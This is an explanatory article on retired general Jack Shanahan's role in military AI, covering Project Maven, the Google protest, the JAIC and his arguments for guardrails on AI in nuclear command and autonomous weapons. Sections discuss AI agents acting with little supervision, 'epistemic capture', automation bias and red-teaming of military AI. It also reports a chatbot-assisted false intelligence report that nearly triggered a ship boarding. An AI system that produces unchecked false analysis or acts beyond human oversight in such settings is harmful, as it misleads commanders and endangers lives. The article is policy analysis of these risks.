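# Jack Shanahan on military AI: from Project Maven and the Joint AI Center to calls for guardrails

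## What did Shanahan build, and what did he argue, while in uniform?

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first two large efforts to put modern artificial intelligence into military use. From April 2017 to December 2018 he directed Project Maven, which applied computer vision (software that recognizes objects in images) to drone video. He then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC, a new office created to spread AI across the Defense Department, and led it until he retired in the summer of 2020. Since then he has kept pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster while asking for limits on some of its uses, including nuclear launch.

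Shanahan came to AI from military aviation and intelligence rather than computer science. The official biography attached to his written statement to the Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), lists a chemistry degree, years as a weapons system officer in F-4 and F-15E fighters, and command of the 25th Air Force, where he led 30,000 people in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Maven began in that field because the military was recording far more video than its people could watch.

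### Project Maven

In 2015 Shanahan moved to the Pentagon office that oversees defense intelligence. In a 2021 podcast with ITIF, a Washington think tank, he said analysts were sitting in front of screens for 12 hours at a time trying to interpret footage. He gave the problem to a Marine colonel on his staff, Drew Cukor. They found nothing inside the Defense Department ready to field within a year, so they went to commercial companies, which told them computer vision could do the job.

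Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, made the effort official on April 26, 2017. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He wanted algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts" integrated into existing military systems in 90-day steps.

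Gregory Allen (2017) described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how this worked in practice. Analysts worked with video from three types of drone, the small ScanEagle and the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper. A single drone produced many terabytes a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars, people or activities in the video and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

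To train a model to do the counting, staff first had to gather footage. Shanahan told ITIF that they sometimes drove pickup trucks from site to site to collect tapes. Then they labeled by hand what each image showed. The first training sets used more than 150,000 labeled images, and the team aimed for a million by the end of January 2018, because a truck looks different from another altitude, from another angle, or through a poorer camera. Developers used these images to train deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The department's ordinary computers were nearly useless for this, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors.

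The trained model then scanned drone video, picked out objects, sorted them into classes, tracked them and alerted an analyst, who judged what the detection meant. The model started with 38 classes, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, and Cukor hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Users told the developers where the software failed, and the developers revised it.

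The first algorithms reached analysts supporting real missions against ISIS in early December 2017, just over six months after the project received its funding. Allen called this a "frankly incredible success" for a project that had started with six people and cost about $70 million. He wrote that within weeks of the first fielding, however, and he cited praise from users but no error rates. Shanahan was less enthusiastic later, telling ITIF that the first algorithm was "crude and brittle" and that what mattered was showing that such a project could be done at all.

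The department chose drone video deliberately, after outside experts advised it to begin with a data-heavy problem in which no lives depended on the answer and an occasional mistake would do little harm. Allen accepted that counting cars fits this description but pointed out that the same footage can help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and therefore whether US forces may attack them.

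Maven has since grown well past drone video. Its successor in name, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines many sources of intelligence and speeds up targeting. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, after its use in the Iran war, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In a March 2026 memo that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, the Pentagon's deputy chief ordered that the system become a formal program with stable funding.

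### The dispute with Google

Maven signed four Silicon Valley start-ups within its first four months, and Google about two months later. The project was not secret, and in October 2017 Shanahan presented it to more than 300 people from industry and academia at an event that Air University, the Air Force's education arm, wrote up. But Google's part in it was not publicly known until the technology site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018. The Intercept (2019) called the award to Google a "quiet effort".

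Google employees then petitioned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported in May that more than 3,000 people had signed and about a dozen had resigned. Those who resigned gave reasons ranging from ethical concerns to the company's lack of transparency.

Google's management made concessions in stages. In April, according to an earlier Fortune (2018) article, the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles, that it would take on no more such work without them, and that she was sorry it had signed the Maven contract before it had any. In June, Google reportedly told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. One engineer who had quit in protest told Business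 Insider that this was the best outcome for the contract, but that he would not celebrate until he had seen the principles.

In a written reply to Senator Gary Peters, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502* of March 2019, Shanahan said that Google had been one of many subcontractors, that it had finished the work it agreed to do, and that private companies may choose their contracts. He declined to guess at Google's motives. He conceded that most AI companies do not need Pentagon money and that their employees may have ethical concerns about national security work, and he concluded that the department needed "two-way transparency" with them.

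By November 2019 Shanahan was speaking more freely, on stage with Google's Kent Walker. According to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*, he blamed the failure on both sides' unwillingness to explain what they were doing, which had left room for "wild stories". He called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", meaning that it was better to have this quarrel in peacetime than on the verge of a conflict, when the military would be asking for help. He said Maven was not a weapons project and "was not controversial to me." Walker said Google had paused over one contract while it wrote its principles and had never turned away from defense work. Two years later Shanahan still defended the Google engineers on the project, calling them world class and "not the ones protesting".

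Shanahan's diagnosis covers only part of the complaint. An employee who resigned over secrecy might have stayed if Google had been open from the start, but a fuller explanation of Maven would hardly have satisfied the petitioners, who wanted Google never to build warfare technology. The distinction between Maven and weapons was also less clear than Shanahan suggested. Cukor told a conference in 2017 that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", although he added that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Software that finds vehicles and people in drone footage can contribute to a strike without choosing its target, and the two sides disagreed about whether that was weapons work. Maven's later move into targeting makes the protesters' worry look better founded than Shanahan allowed in 2019.

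But the protesters' victory has not lasted. Google has since signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and a Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that job cuts across the industry had made that sort of internal pushback harder.

### The Joint AI Center

Maven served only the intelligence branch. In June 2018 the deputy secretary of defense, Patrick Shanahan (no relation), ordered the JAIC created to do the same kind of work for the rest of the department. The JAIC's job was to put AI that already worked, most of it commercial, into daily use. Basic research stayed with other agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research arm. The JAIC was also supposed to coordinate every AI project in the department above $15 million a year, though it did not control the money.

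Jack Shanahan had been in the job for a little over two months, and had a staff of 30, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on March 12, 2019. His priorities were speed, scale and talent. He wanted early successes to win over doubters, and shared data, tools and cloud computing so that each service would not have to start from nothing. He said there were too few AI specialists and that building up a supply would take decades. He told the senators that the department had counted 511 projects focused mainly on AI in fiscal 2018, and he wondered whether they served a common purpose. The 2020 budget request included $268 million for the JAIC and $250 million for Maven.

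The urgency came from China and Russia, whose military investments, he wrote in his prepared statement, threatened to erode American advantages. When Peters asked about ethics, Shanahan answered that Maven's algorithms were "light years away from SKYNET", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He was more concerned with how well algorithms perform and how they fail. For autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, he relied on existing Pentagon policy and rigorous testing. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono in writing that the JAIC would help shape international norms "while precluding unnecessary restrictions" on American AI development.

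The JAIC's first projects had little to do with combat. One predicted mechanical faults in H-60 helicopters, and another helped people respond to wildfires and hurricanes. In his Senate statement, Shanahan justified them mostly on practical grounds. The helicopter project had enough data to train algorithms and offered a measurable return, and the defense secretary wanted better maintenance rates. Disaster relief could reuse tools from Maven, and outside partners would gladly join the work. About a year after the JAIC began, Shanahan added in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that lower-risk uses let the department learn how to manage AI "without disrupting existing operations or risking lives".

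This was the planned order of work, and it always included combat. In the same interview he listed what the JAIC was taking up next, including command and control across all the services, faster links from sensors to weapons, and targeting.

He also named five ethical principles then under consideration, which the department formally adopted in February 2020. AI was to be

- responsible, with people exercising judgment and answering for the outcome;
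- equitable, with deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable, so that staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data;
- reliable, with defined uses and testing throughout a system's life;
- governable, so that people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off.

Shanahan told the CTC that the military would not use AI for a mission if it could not do so ethically. Asked about rivals with fewer scruples, he predicted that their advantages would be temporary and that careful testing would prevail in the long run. He offered no evidence for this, and it is hard to see what evidence could have existed in 2019. But much of his position depends on this prediction, because it let him promise both restraint and military superiority.

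### The Georgetown talk

The fullest record of Shanahan's views on limits while in office is a talk he gave at Georgetown University in September 2019. The source is a news story, Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), which quotes him in places but gives some of his most quotable positions in the reporter's paraphrase.

Shanahan said that the audience would find "no stronger proponent" of AI across the Defense Department, and that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause". The reporter put this more strongly, writing that nuclear launch is the last thing Shanahan would integrate AI with.

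The question was under debate that month. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that America needed a "dead hand", named after the Soviet system designed to order a nuclear launch automatically if an attack wiped out the leadership. O'Brien (2019) argued against the idea in the same journal, in *Whither Skynet?*. Shanahan had read Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and answered, "No. We do not."

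He gave two reasons for caution. The first was that this is "the ultimate human decision", which would hold however good the machines became. He also cited "the immaturity of technology today" and the need for a lot of time to test, an objection that better technology could remove. He did not say in 2019 which reason mattered more. He also did not go into the many supporting tasks around a launch decision, such as warning and intelligence analysis, which he discussed at length in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

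He was much less hesitant about conventional weapons. "We will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems," he said, to gain an advantage, save lives and deter war. The reporter's summary, again not a direct quote, was that humans would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Shanahan's quoted promises were about procedure. The military would start with narrow uses, such as a small drone that helps troops clear a cave, and would use experiments, simulation and wargames to find out what a system can and cannot do before producing it in quantity.

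Shanahan was openly uncomfortable with treaties. He said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI because it was unhelpful for what is "largely a commercial technology". He preferred "international rules and norms", at least as a starting point. The reporter suggested he did so because norms do not bind the United States as formal agreements do, but Shanahan did not give that reason. His stated reason is weak if he meant it to rule out treaties, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that ordinary industry makes and trades. It is stronger as a warning that AI would be hard to count and inspect, but he did not develop it that way.

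Shanahan called the fearful hype around the subject "a little dangerous" because most of it was uninformed and some of it came from Hollywood. He did not expect the worst case "any time in my immediate future". He kept to this view after leaving office, telling ITIF in 2021 that he took artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, "off the table" and left it to researchers looking 50 to 100 years ahead. He was also optimistic that better information could reduce civilian casualties, though he told the Georgetown audience that it would never eliminate them: "It's war; bad things are going to happen."

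### Affiliations since 2020

Any industry ties Shanahan has matter in weighing his later views, because someone who argues for military AI may also earn money from it, but the public record on this is thin. CACI, a large defense contractor, has a biography of him on its website, *Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan, United States Air Force (Retired)*, but the page lists no position at CACI and no board seat or advisory post anywhere else. Short biographies often omit such roles, so this is weak evidence that he has none. The only affiliation after retirement that the page lists is his enrollment in a master's program in international studies at North Carolina State University.

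## Why does he think human control of the launch decision is not enough?

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan had made nuclear command the one exception to his support for military AI in 2019, and he welcomed the agreement in a September 2025 essay for *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association. But he thought it dealt with the easiest part of the problem. A president can keep sole authority to launch and still act on a false picture of the world that AI helped to create.

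The Biden–Xi agreement is nonbinding, and Shanahan's endnotes show how little supports it. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, without mentioning AI. The State Department put similar language into its draft declaration on military AI, then left it out of the final version. The word "informing" matters for Shanahan's argument, though he does not dwell on it, because it extends the promise to the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire. The Biden–Xi agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, also treats the agreement as a starting point.

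### What surrounds the decision

Shanahan describes a nuclear launch as the last step of a long process, though people tend to picture it as a single choice by one person. If a country plans to fire before incoming missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide. In other crises, the leader may have days or weeks.

He divides the process in two. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations. US doctrine gives it five functions:

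- force management, which means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces;
- planning how to use the weapons;
- situation monitoring, which means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events;
- decision-making, including the review and consultation that come before an order;
- force direction, which means carrying out the decision, or stopping an attack already ordered.

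Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, buildings, equipment and networks used to do all this. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

A promise that humans will authorize and execute any launch covers only the last two functions, so AI could still be used in the other three. The promise also doesn't cover the many sensors, databases and conventional weapons that are outside both NC2 and NC3 but supply information to them. Shanahan gives his own Project Maven as an example. If a computer vision model misidentifies ordinary trucks as missile launchers and an analyst passes the finding on, it can end up in a nuclear briefing even though no one put AI into a nuclear system.

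Foreign officials have found the distinction between NC2 and NC3 pedantic, since no other nuclear state organizes itself quite as the United States does. Shanahan returned to the essay in a September speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He said the criticism was fair in the past but "much less so today", because frontier models can affect the authority and the machinery in different ways.

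### Four pathways to error

Shanahan's first worry is that errors will grow as they pass between AI models. A flawed output from one model becomes the input of the next, and a small mistake can become a large one by the time it reaches a commander. Models that work well separately may also behave unexpectedly in combination, which he calls emergent behavior. People are supposed to catch these failures, but he expects automation bias, the habit of trusting machines too much, to be worst in a crisis, when staff are frightened and short of time. An enemy could add to the confusion with a fake video of a national leader or disinformation aimed at the warning indicators.

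His second pathway is AI in conventional and intelligence systems next to the nuclear ones. The same errors can occur there, and nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to the information they are reading.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Shanahan. Suppose advisers start with a 1% probability that an attack is under way, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then receive a warning report that is 20 times as likely to appear during an attack as at any other time. Using Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, they multiply the odds by 20 and get 20 to 99, or about 17%. If a second report of the same strength arrives and is independent of the first, they multiply by 20 again and get 400 to 99, or about 80%.

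But if both reports come from the same output of the same model, the second only restates the first and adds no evidence, so the right figure is still about 17%. The advisers who arrive at 80% have done the arithmetic correctly, but they didn't know that the two reports shared a source. Keeping a human in charge of the launch does not give them that information.

Intelligence staff could double-count a source long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects he describes may not differ much from the past. AI makes the mistake easier to make and harder to notice, since one model can contribute to many intelligence products and word the same finding differently in each. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is often cited as an example of human control. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts how satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile in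 1983, and Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He knew exactly which warning system had raised the alarm, but a president reading a summary of many sources might not.

The third pathway is large language models, or LLMs, which Shanahan thought posed "a more immediate and underestimated risk" than their distance from nuclear weapons would suggest. He considered even the best models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. One of his reasons, which will also apply to later models, is that they have very little real experience to learn from. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, and countries have seriously considered using them in few other crises. LLM output can also reach nuclear plans without anyone on a nuclear staff using an LLM. An analyst elsewhere can use one for a routine assessment, which a colleague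 then quotes in a nuclear plan without mentioning where it came from.

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Raw Story's summary of the CNN story, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest. The intelligence report was entirely false, but the military was preparing to board the ship and had planes in the air before anyone discovered the error. One of CNN's sources believed the incident had "almost started a war".

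The account rests on anonymous sources, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, pointed out that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake was discovered. No one was considering a nuclear launch, and someone stopped the operation in time. Even so, this is the best evidence yet for Shanahan's argument, which he had published months earlier. AI-assisted analysis from outside the nuclear system brought two nuclear powers close to a confrontation, even though nobody had handed a decision to a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

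The fourth pathway is AI agents, which can take actions toward a goal with little or no supervision. In 2025 Shanahan thought militaries were highly likely to adopt them but had not yet done so. He expected it to be much harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it toward a task, and he wanted both kinds of control in place before any agent came near nuclear operations, "if ever". This is the least developed part of the essay, and he gives no scenario for it. Agents still raise a separate concern, because a wrong summary has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas an agent may redirect a sensor or change a database before anyone checks its work.

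By his 2026 speech, Shanahan counted AI that acts "on our behalf" among the main nuclear risks. He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious than automation bias. The phrase suggests a commander who depends on a model for their entire understanding of a situation, and so has no independent way to check any of its answers.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Shanahan's other argument would hold even if every AI system worked perfectly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. Submarines at sea and mobile land-based missile launchers provide most of that confidence because they are hard to find. If AI could sift sensor data to track them reliably, the country that owns them might fear losing them all in a first strike and, in a crisis, might shoot first. The side doing the tracking might also be tempted to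 strike while it had the advantage. He thinks the danger is greater still if a country pairs such tracking with automated launch decisions.

He does not estimate how soon this could happen. It would be technically difficult, since an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at once, and a single survivor could still destroy many cities. But a government that merely suspects its submarines are visible may build more weapons or prepare to launch sooner. Shanahan makes a similar point that the mere belief that a rival is removing humans from nuclear decisions could be destabilizing.

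He accepts that AI can also improve stability, through better early warning, more reliable warheads and easier checking of arms control agreements. But he thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh these benefits.

### What he wants done

Shanahan mainly asks for study and disclosure. He wants anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to have to disclose it. He also wants military and intelligence leaders to map how AI in ordinary systems could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely ways to the most dangerous, and "red teams" to attack those systems to find their weaknesses. He says leaders of nuclear states should publicly commit to human control. If analysis shows that AI's combined effects are bad enough, he thinks governments should impose guardrails or bans.

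Disclosure is the easiest of these. The worked example shows that it would have to identify which reports share a model or a source, because a note that an analyst used AI is little help to someone with ten minutes to decide. Mapping is far harder. Shanahan says no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and that the studies will need constant revision as AI advances.

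His position on adoption also contains a tension. He says there may be no better case than nuclear operations for the precautionary principle, the rule against taking a possibly catastrophic step until there is good reason to think it safe. But he also says the goal is not to halt adoption, and he names only launch authority as a use that governments should prohibit now. The military would therefore keep installing AI in the systems around the launch decision while the studies that might rule out some of those uses are still under way.

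Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar who joined Shanahan's panel in September 2026, starts from similar principles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he favors AI where it can improve safety and efficiency, as in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that avoiding catastrophe comes first and humans still exercise judgment in critical decisions. This approach sorts uses by danger, which is easier to apply than Shanahan's demand to trace everything. It works well for maintenance but is more doubtful for planning, because a bad assumption in a plan can determine which options a president sees months later. Lin has since moved closer to Shanahan's concern. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warned that current systems could magnify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders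 with information.

A numerical ceiling on the risk of accidental launch would be stricter than a promise of human control, because it would count a launch that a misinformed president ordered by mistake. A government would have to show that adding an AI system kept the yearly probability below an agreed figure, much as regulators of nuclear power plants set limits on the risk of serious accidents. That probability would be hard to measure, because engineers can test a valve thousands of times but have no comparable record of nuclear crises. If Shanahan is right about simulation, no one could demonstrate that a system met the limit. The number might be more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying that either is safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a more modest step, a standard way of assessing hazards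 such as automation bias, invented outputs and software vulnerabilities before AI goes into NC3.

### Does the argument hold up?

One factual claim in the essay is too strong. Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. Six months earlier, Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, had said publicly that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, according to The War Zone's *This is how the military wants AI to help*. That same month, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to humans. Shanahan himself quotes this testimony as an example of the public commitment he wants. He also predicts in the essay that AI will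 probably enter NC3 within ten years.

The claim could hold if "directly" and "formal" are read so narrowly that they cover only AI with a set place in the launch procedure. Even then, the lack of evidence about other countries proves little. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, found both the United States and China opaque about AI's role in their systems. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, that as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in NC3. If Shanahan understated how far the plans had gone, his warning is more urgent than he suggested.

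A common objection to alarm about AI and nuclear weapons is that leaders have little reason to delegate the launch decision. No president or general secretary wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and a country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for a human to decide. This is a good but incomplete reply to the fear of an automated launch, because some leaders might have a motive to delegate. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses how automation might make a nuclear threat more credible, since the leader who made it could no longer back down.

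The objection does not answer Shanahan's main worry, though, which is about what leaders believe when they make the decision themselves. A leader who would never give up the power to launch may gladly accept a faster intelligence summary, and may do so precisely to stay in control.

A harder objection for him is that the present system is already bad. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president with a few minutes to decide can do little to adapt a prepared nuclear option, for example by sparing certain targets. An AI tool might work out the consequences of alternatives quickly enough for the president to choose more carefully. As Agahi (2026) noted in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, early warning is already partly automated, so rejecting new AI would not leave decisions to unaided human judgment. Shanahan partly concedes this in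 an endnote, where he says that people who dismiss a machine's output in favor of gut instinct could be just as calamitous. His argument does not show that AI would make nuclear decisions worse overall, but it does show why better answers from a tool are not enough if its users cannot tell when those answers repeat an error that has already reached them by another route.

### Policy in 2026

Since the essay, US commanders have continued to promise human control. In June 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the new head of Strategic Command, told DefenseScoop that the command would keep a human in the loop for its nuclear forces, and that AI was helping his staff "accelerate decision loops." Shanahan thinks that speed could make the human's review less meaningful. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks that month that the Pentagon's main interest in AI was outside nuclear command,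 control and communications (NC3), in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although they noted some work on NC3 cybersecurity. This is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan expects AI to influence launch decisions indirectly through planning and intelligence.

Traditional arms control has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor, and a conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that governments may find it easier to cooperate on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. The University of Pennsylvania center is only now starting a project to identify measures for such cooperation. The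 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, wants every nuclear state to conduct new "fail-safe" reviews that take AI into account. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that the integration is already under way and that safeguards are missing.

In his September speech, Shanahan said he hoped an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi would begin to turn the 2024 principle into concrete measures. Two months later, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for that step. A modest first step would be to bring back the 2022 promise of human control over the actions that inform a nuclear decision, this time including China and naming AI. Governments could not easily verify each other's compliance, but each could start by checking its own.

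## What limits does he want on AI in targeting and autonomous weapons?

Shanahan wants the military to adopt AI faster, and he doesn't propose a ban on its use in conventional weapons. His limits there are mostly conditions that a system has to meet, such as tests, legal reviews, training, and a human with enough time to say no.

Shanahan argued for moving faster on AI in December 2023, at a forum on AI and national security that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators. In his *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he wrote that AI budgets had not kept up with defense leaders' speeches or the pace of private industry, and should rise substantially. He thought the Defense Department was too averse to risk, which "leads down a path toward irrelevance and even obsolescence." He also did not rule out letting machines use weapons under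 conditions that humans define.

In the same statement, he asked for AI assurance (testing, red-teaming and responsible-use checks) throughout a system's life, and he saw "no inherent contradiction" between assurance and speed. Under his approach, which was much like Maven's, the military would release a basic version early, have developers, testers and users improve it together, test it in exercises and wargames, and decide in advance who may accept which risks.

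This is a good answer to people who see testing as one long delay at the end of a project. But testing still needs skilled people and realistic test ranges, so the two goals are compatible only if leaders fund both. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, suggest that leaders have not done so. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry also found that the department had cleared many more frontier models for secret networks without increasing its capacity to evaluate them to match.

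### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy already imposes some of the conditions Shanahan wants. During the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he explained Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rule on autonomy in weapon systems, and stressed that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Its main restrictions apply when a weapon selects its own target, rather than flying to a coordinate or attacking something that people chose beforehand. Senior Pentagon officials must review such a weapon before design begins and again before troops receive it. Commanders must also know whether they can recall, divert or disable it after launch.

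The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Shanahan said "you can parse all day long". The phrase doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. An officer who approves a launch but never sees what the weapon hits might satisfy the wording. Diplomats often use the term "meaningful human control" instead, and Shanahan noted that people confuse the two.

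He says the restrictions also do little about software that only recommends targets. The Maven Smart System does not fire weapons, so its users can work through hundreds of targets a day without triggering the reviews required for weapons that select their own targets.

### A weapon's whole life

Shanahan made his most detailed proposal in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, a 2025 paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological rivalry. He wanted the Pentagon to build on the directive's two reviews and set conditions for every stage of an autonomous system's life, from the first statement of need to retirement. Commanders in the field would get their own version, because they will be accountable for what these systems do.

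In the paper, he expects almost all decision support software to keep some human oversight, but says some AI weapons could have lethal and irreversible effects with little or no human intervention after release. His firmest rule is never to use an advanced AI system for the first time in combat. He also wants independent red teams to test each system.

This hypothetical example, which is not Shanahan's, shows how his stages would work. A drone searches a stretch of desert for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without radio contact.

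Before development, the drone's sponsors would have to explain why they need a weapon that selects its own targets. If a crew could do the job with an ordinary drone and a radio link, the project could end there. Lawyers would ask whether software could tell a launcher from a fuel truck reliably enough to comply with the law of war. Senior officials would also hold their first review.

During research, the developers would define the terrain, weather and targets the drone is meant for. If it worked only in clear daylight, the military would have to restrict it to those conditions or send it back. Shanahan wants common technical standards across the services and allies, so buyers could reject a contract that made the drone hard to update or connect with other systems.

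Testers would then try the complete drone in conditions as close to war as possible. A red team might set out decoys, interfere with the sensors and park civilian trucks beside the launchers. The drone should fail if it attacked the trucks or if nobody could predict when it would. Crews would also use it in exercises, because Shanahan wants the military to measure people's readiness to work with a machine as carefully as it measures the machine's readiness. Even an accurate drone should fail at this stage if its operators cannot tell when to distrust it. Senior officials would hold their second review only after these tests and exercises.

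Political leaders might forbid using the drone against a nuclear-armed country even if it had passed every test and never missed. If the launchers could carry nuclear missiles, attacking them might look like the start of a disarming first strike, the danger Shanahan described in his nuclear essay.

Shanahan asks commanders to understand whether a weapon can be recalled, but he does not insist that every weapon have this ability. In war, the drone might therefore still be allowed even if it had no radio contact and could not be recalled. The commander could limit the search area and flight time, or refuse to launch if refugees might enter the area before the fuel ran out. After the mission, staff would compare the results with the tests. Shanahan told the Council that AI models drift as they process new data and need regular updates. If an update changed how the drone identified targets, the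 military should test the drone again, and retire it if the errors continued.

The framework gives many people a reason to stop the drone but rarely requires them to. Shanahan does not say what rate of error is too high. He lets the department decide when handing over the use of force "crosses an ethical line", the question that supporters of a ban most want settled. A Pentagon determined to have the drone could complete every stage and still approve a bad weapon. One of the paper's six priorities, to "embrace field to learn principles", is also hard to reconcile with the rule against first use in combat, unless the learning happens in exercises.

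### AI targeting in the Iran war

The Iran war was mostly a test of decision support. The Council on Foreign Relations held its panel on June 9, 2026, according to its *Drone Warfare* page. That was two months after the main fighting stopped. One panelist said he could not point to a true AI-enabled drone swarm anywhere in the world. The uncorrected transcript attributes this remark to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, but it was probably Shanahan's, because another panelist soon credited "Jack" with bringing up swarms.

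Shanahan distinguished between finding, nominating and approving a target. Finding means discovering that something might be worth attacking. AI can help a great deal with this, and he said the Maven Smart System draws on 170 sources of information. Nominating means putting the target forward for a strike. Approving means deciding to attack, which he said a human does, usually a three-star commander.

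Staff vet deliberate targets in advance, sometimes by years. Dynamic targets, such as a person coming out of a bunker, appear during the fighting, and Shanahan said the process from discovery to approval can then take less than ten minutes. As with nuclear launch, a promise of human approval doesn't cover how the target was found or how long anyone looked at it.

Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data for 13,000 American strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They write that Central Command, which ran the war, used AI to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Feldstein described all 13,000 strikes as AI-assisted. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) gives a similar total but says only that AI helped to plan operations.

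Feldstein also estimated that a thousand strikes in a day leaves about seventy seconds for each decision. The correct figure is 86 seconds, assuming one person reviews every target in turn without a break. Many teams work at once, and they had vetted many of the targets before the war, so neither number measures how long anyone spent on a decision. When asked whether a person would have checked each of the thousand sites, Shanahan said any targeting team would start from the position that someone must. He was describing normal practice and did not claim to know what happened.

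He was more worried about the pressure to keep going. In his experience, about two weeks into any conflict the prepared target list runs low and leaders start asking for more. If AI can always supply more targets, the people who approve strikes may start rubber-stamping them. He also disliked the boasting about a thousand targets a day. "Maybe you only need to hit ten targets," he said, if those are the ones that bring down the regime. The war's outcome gives this some support. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reported that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones despite the bombing, and that its government was still in place in June.

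### The school in Minab

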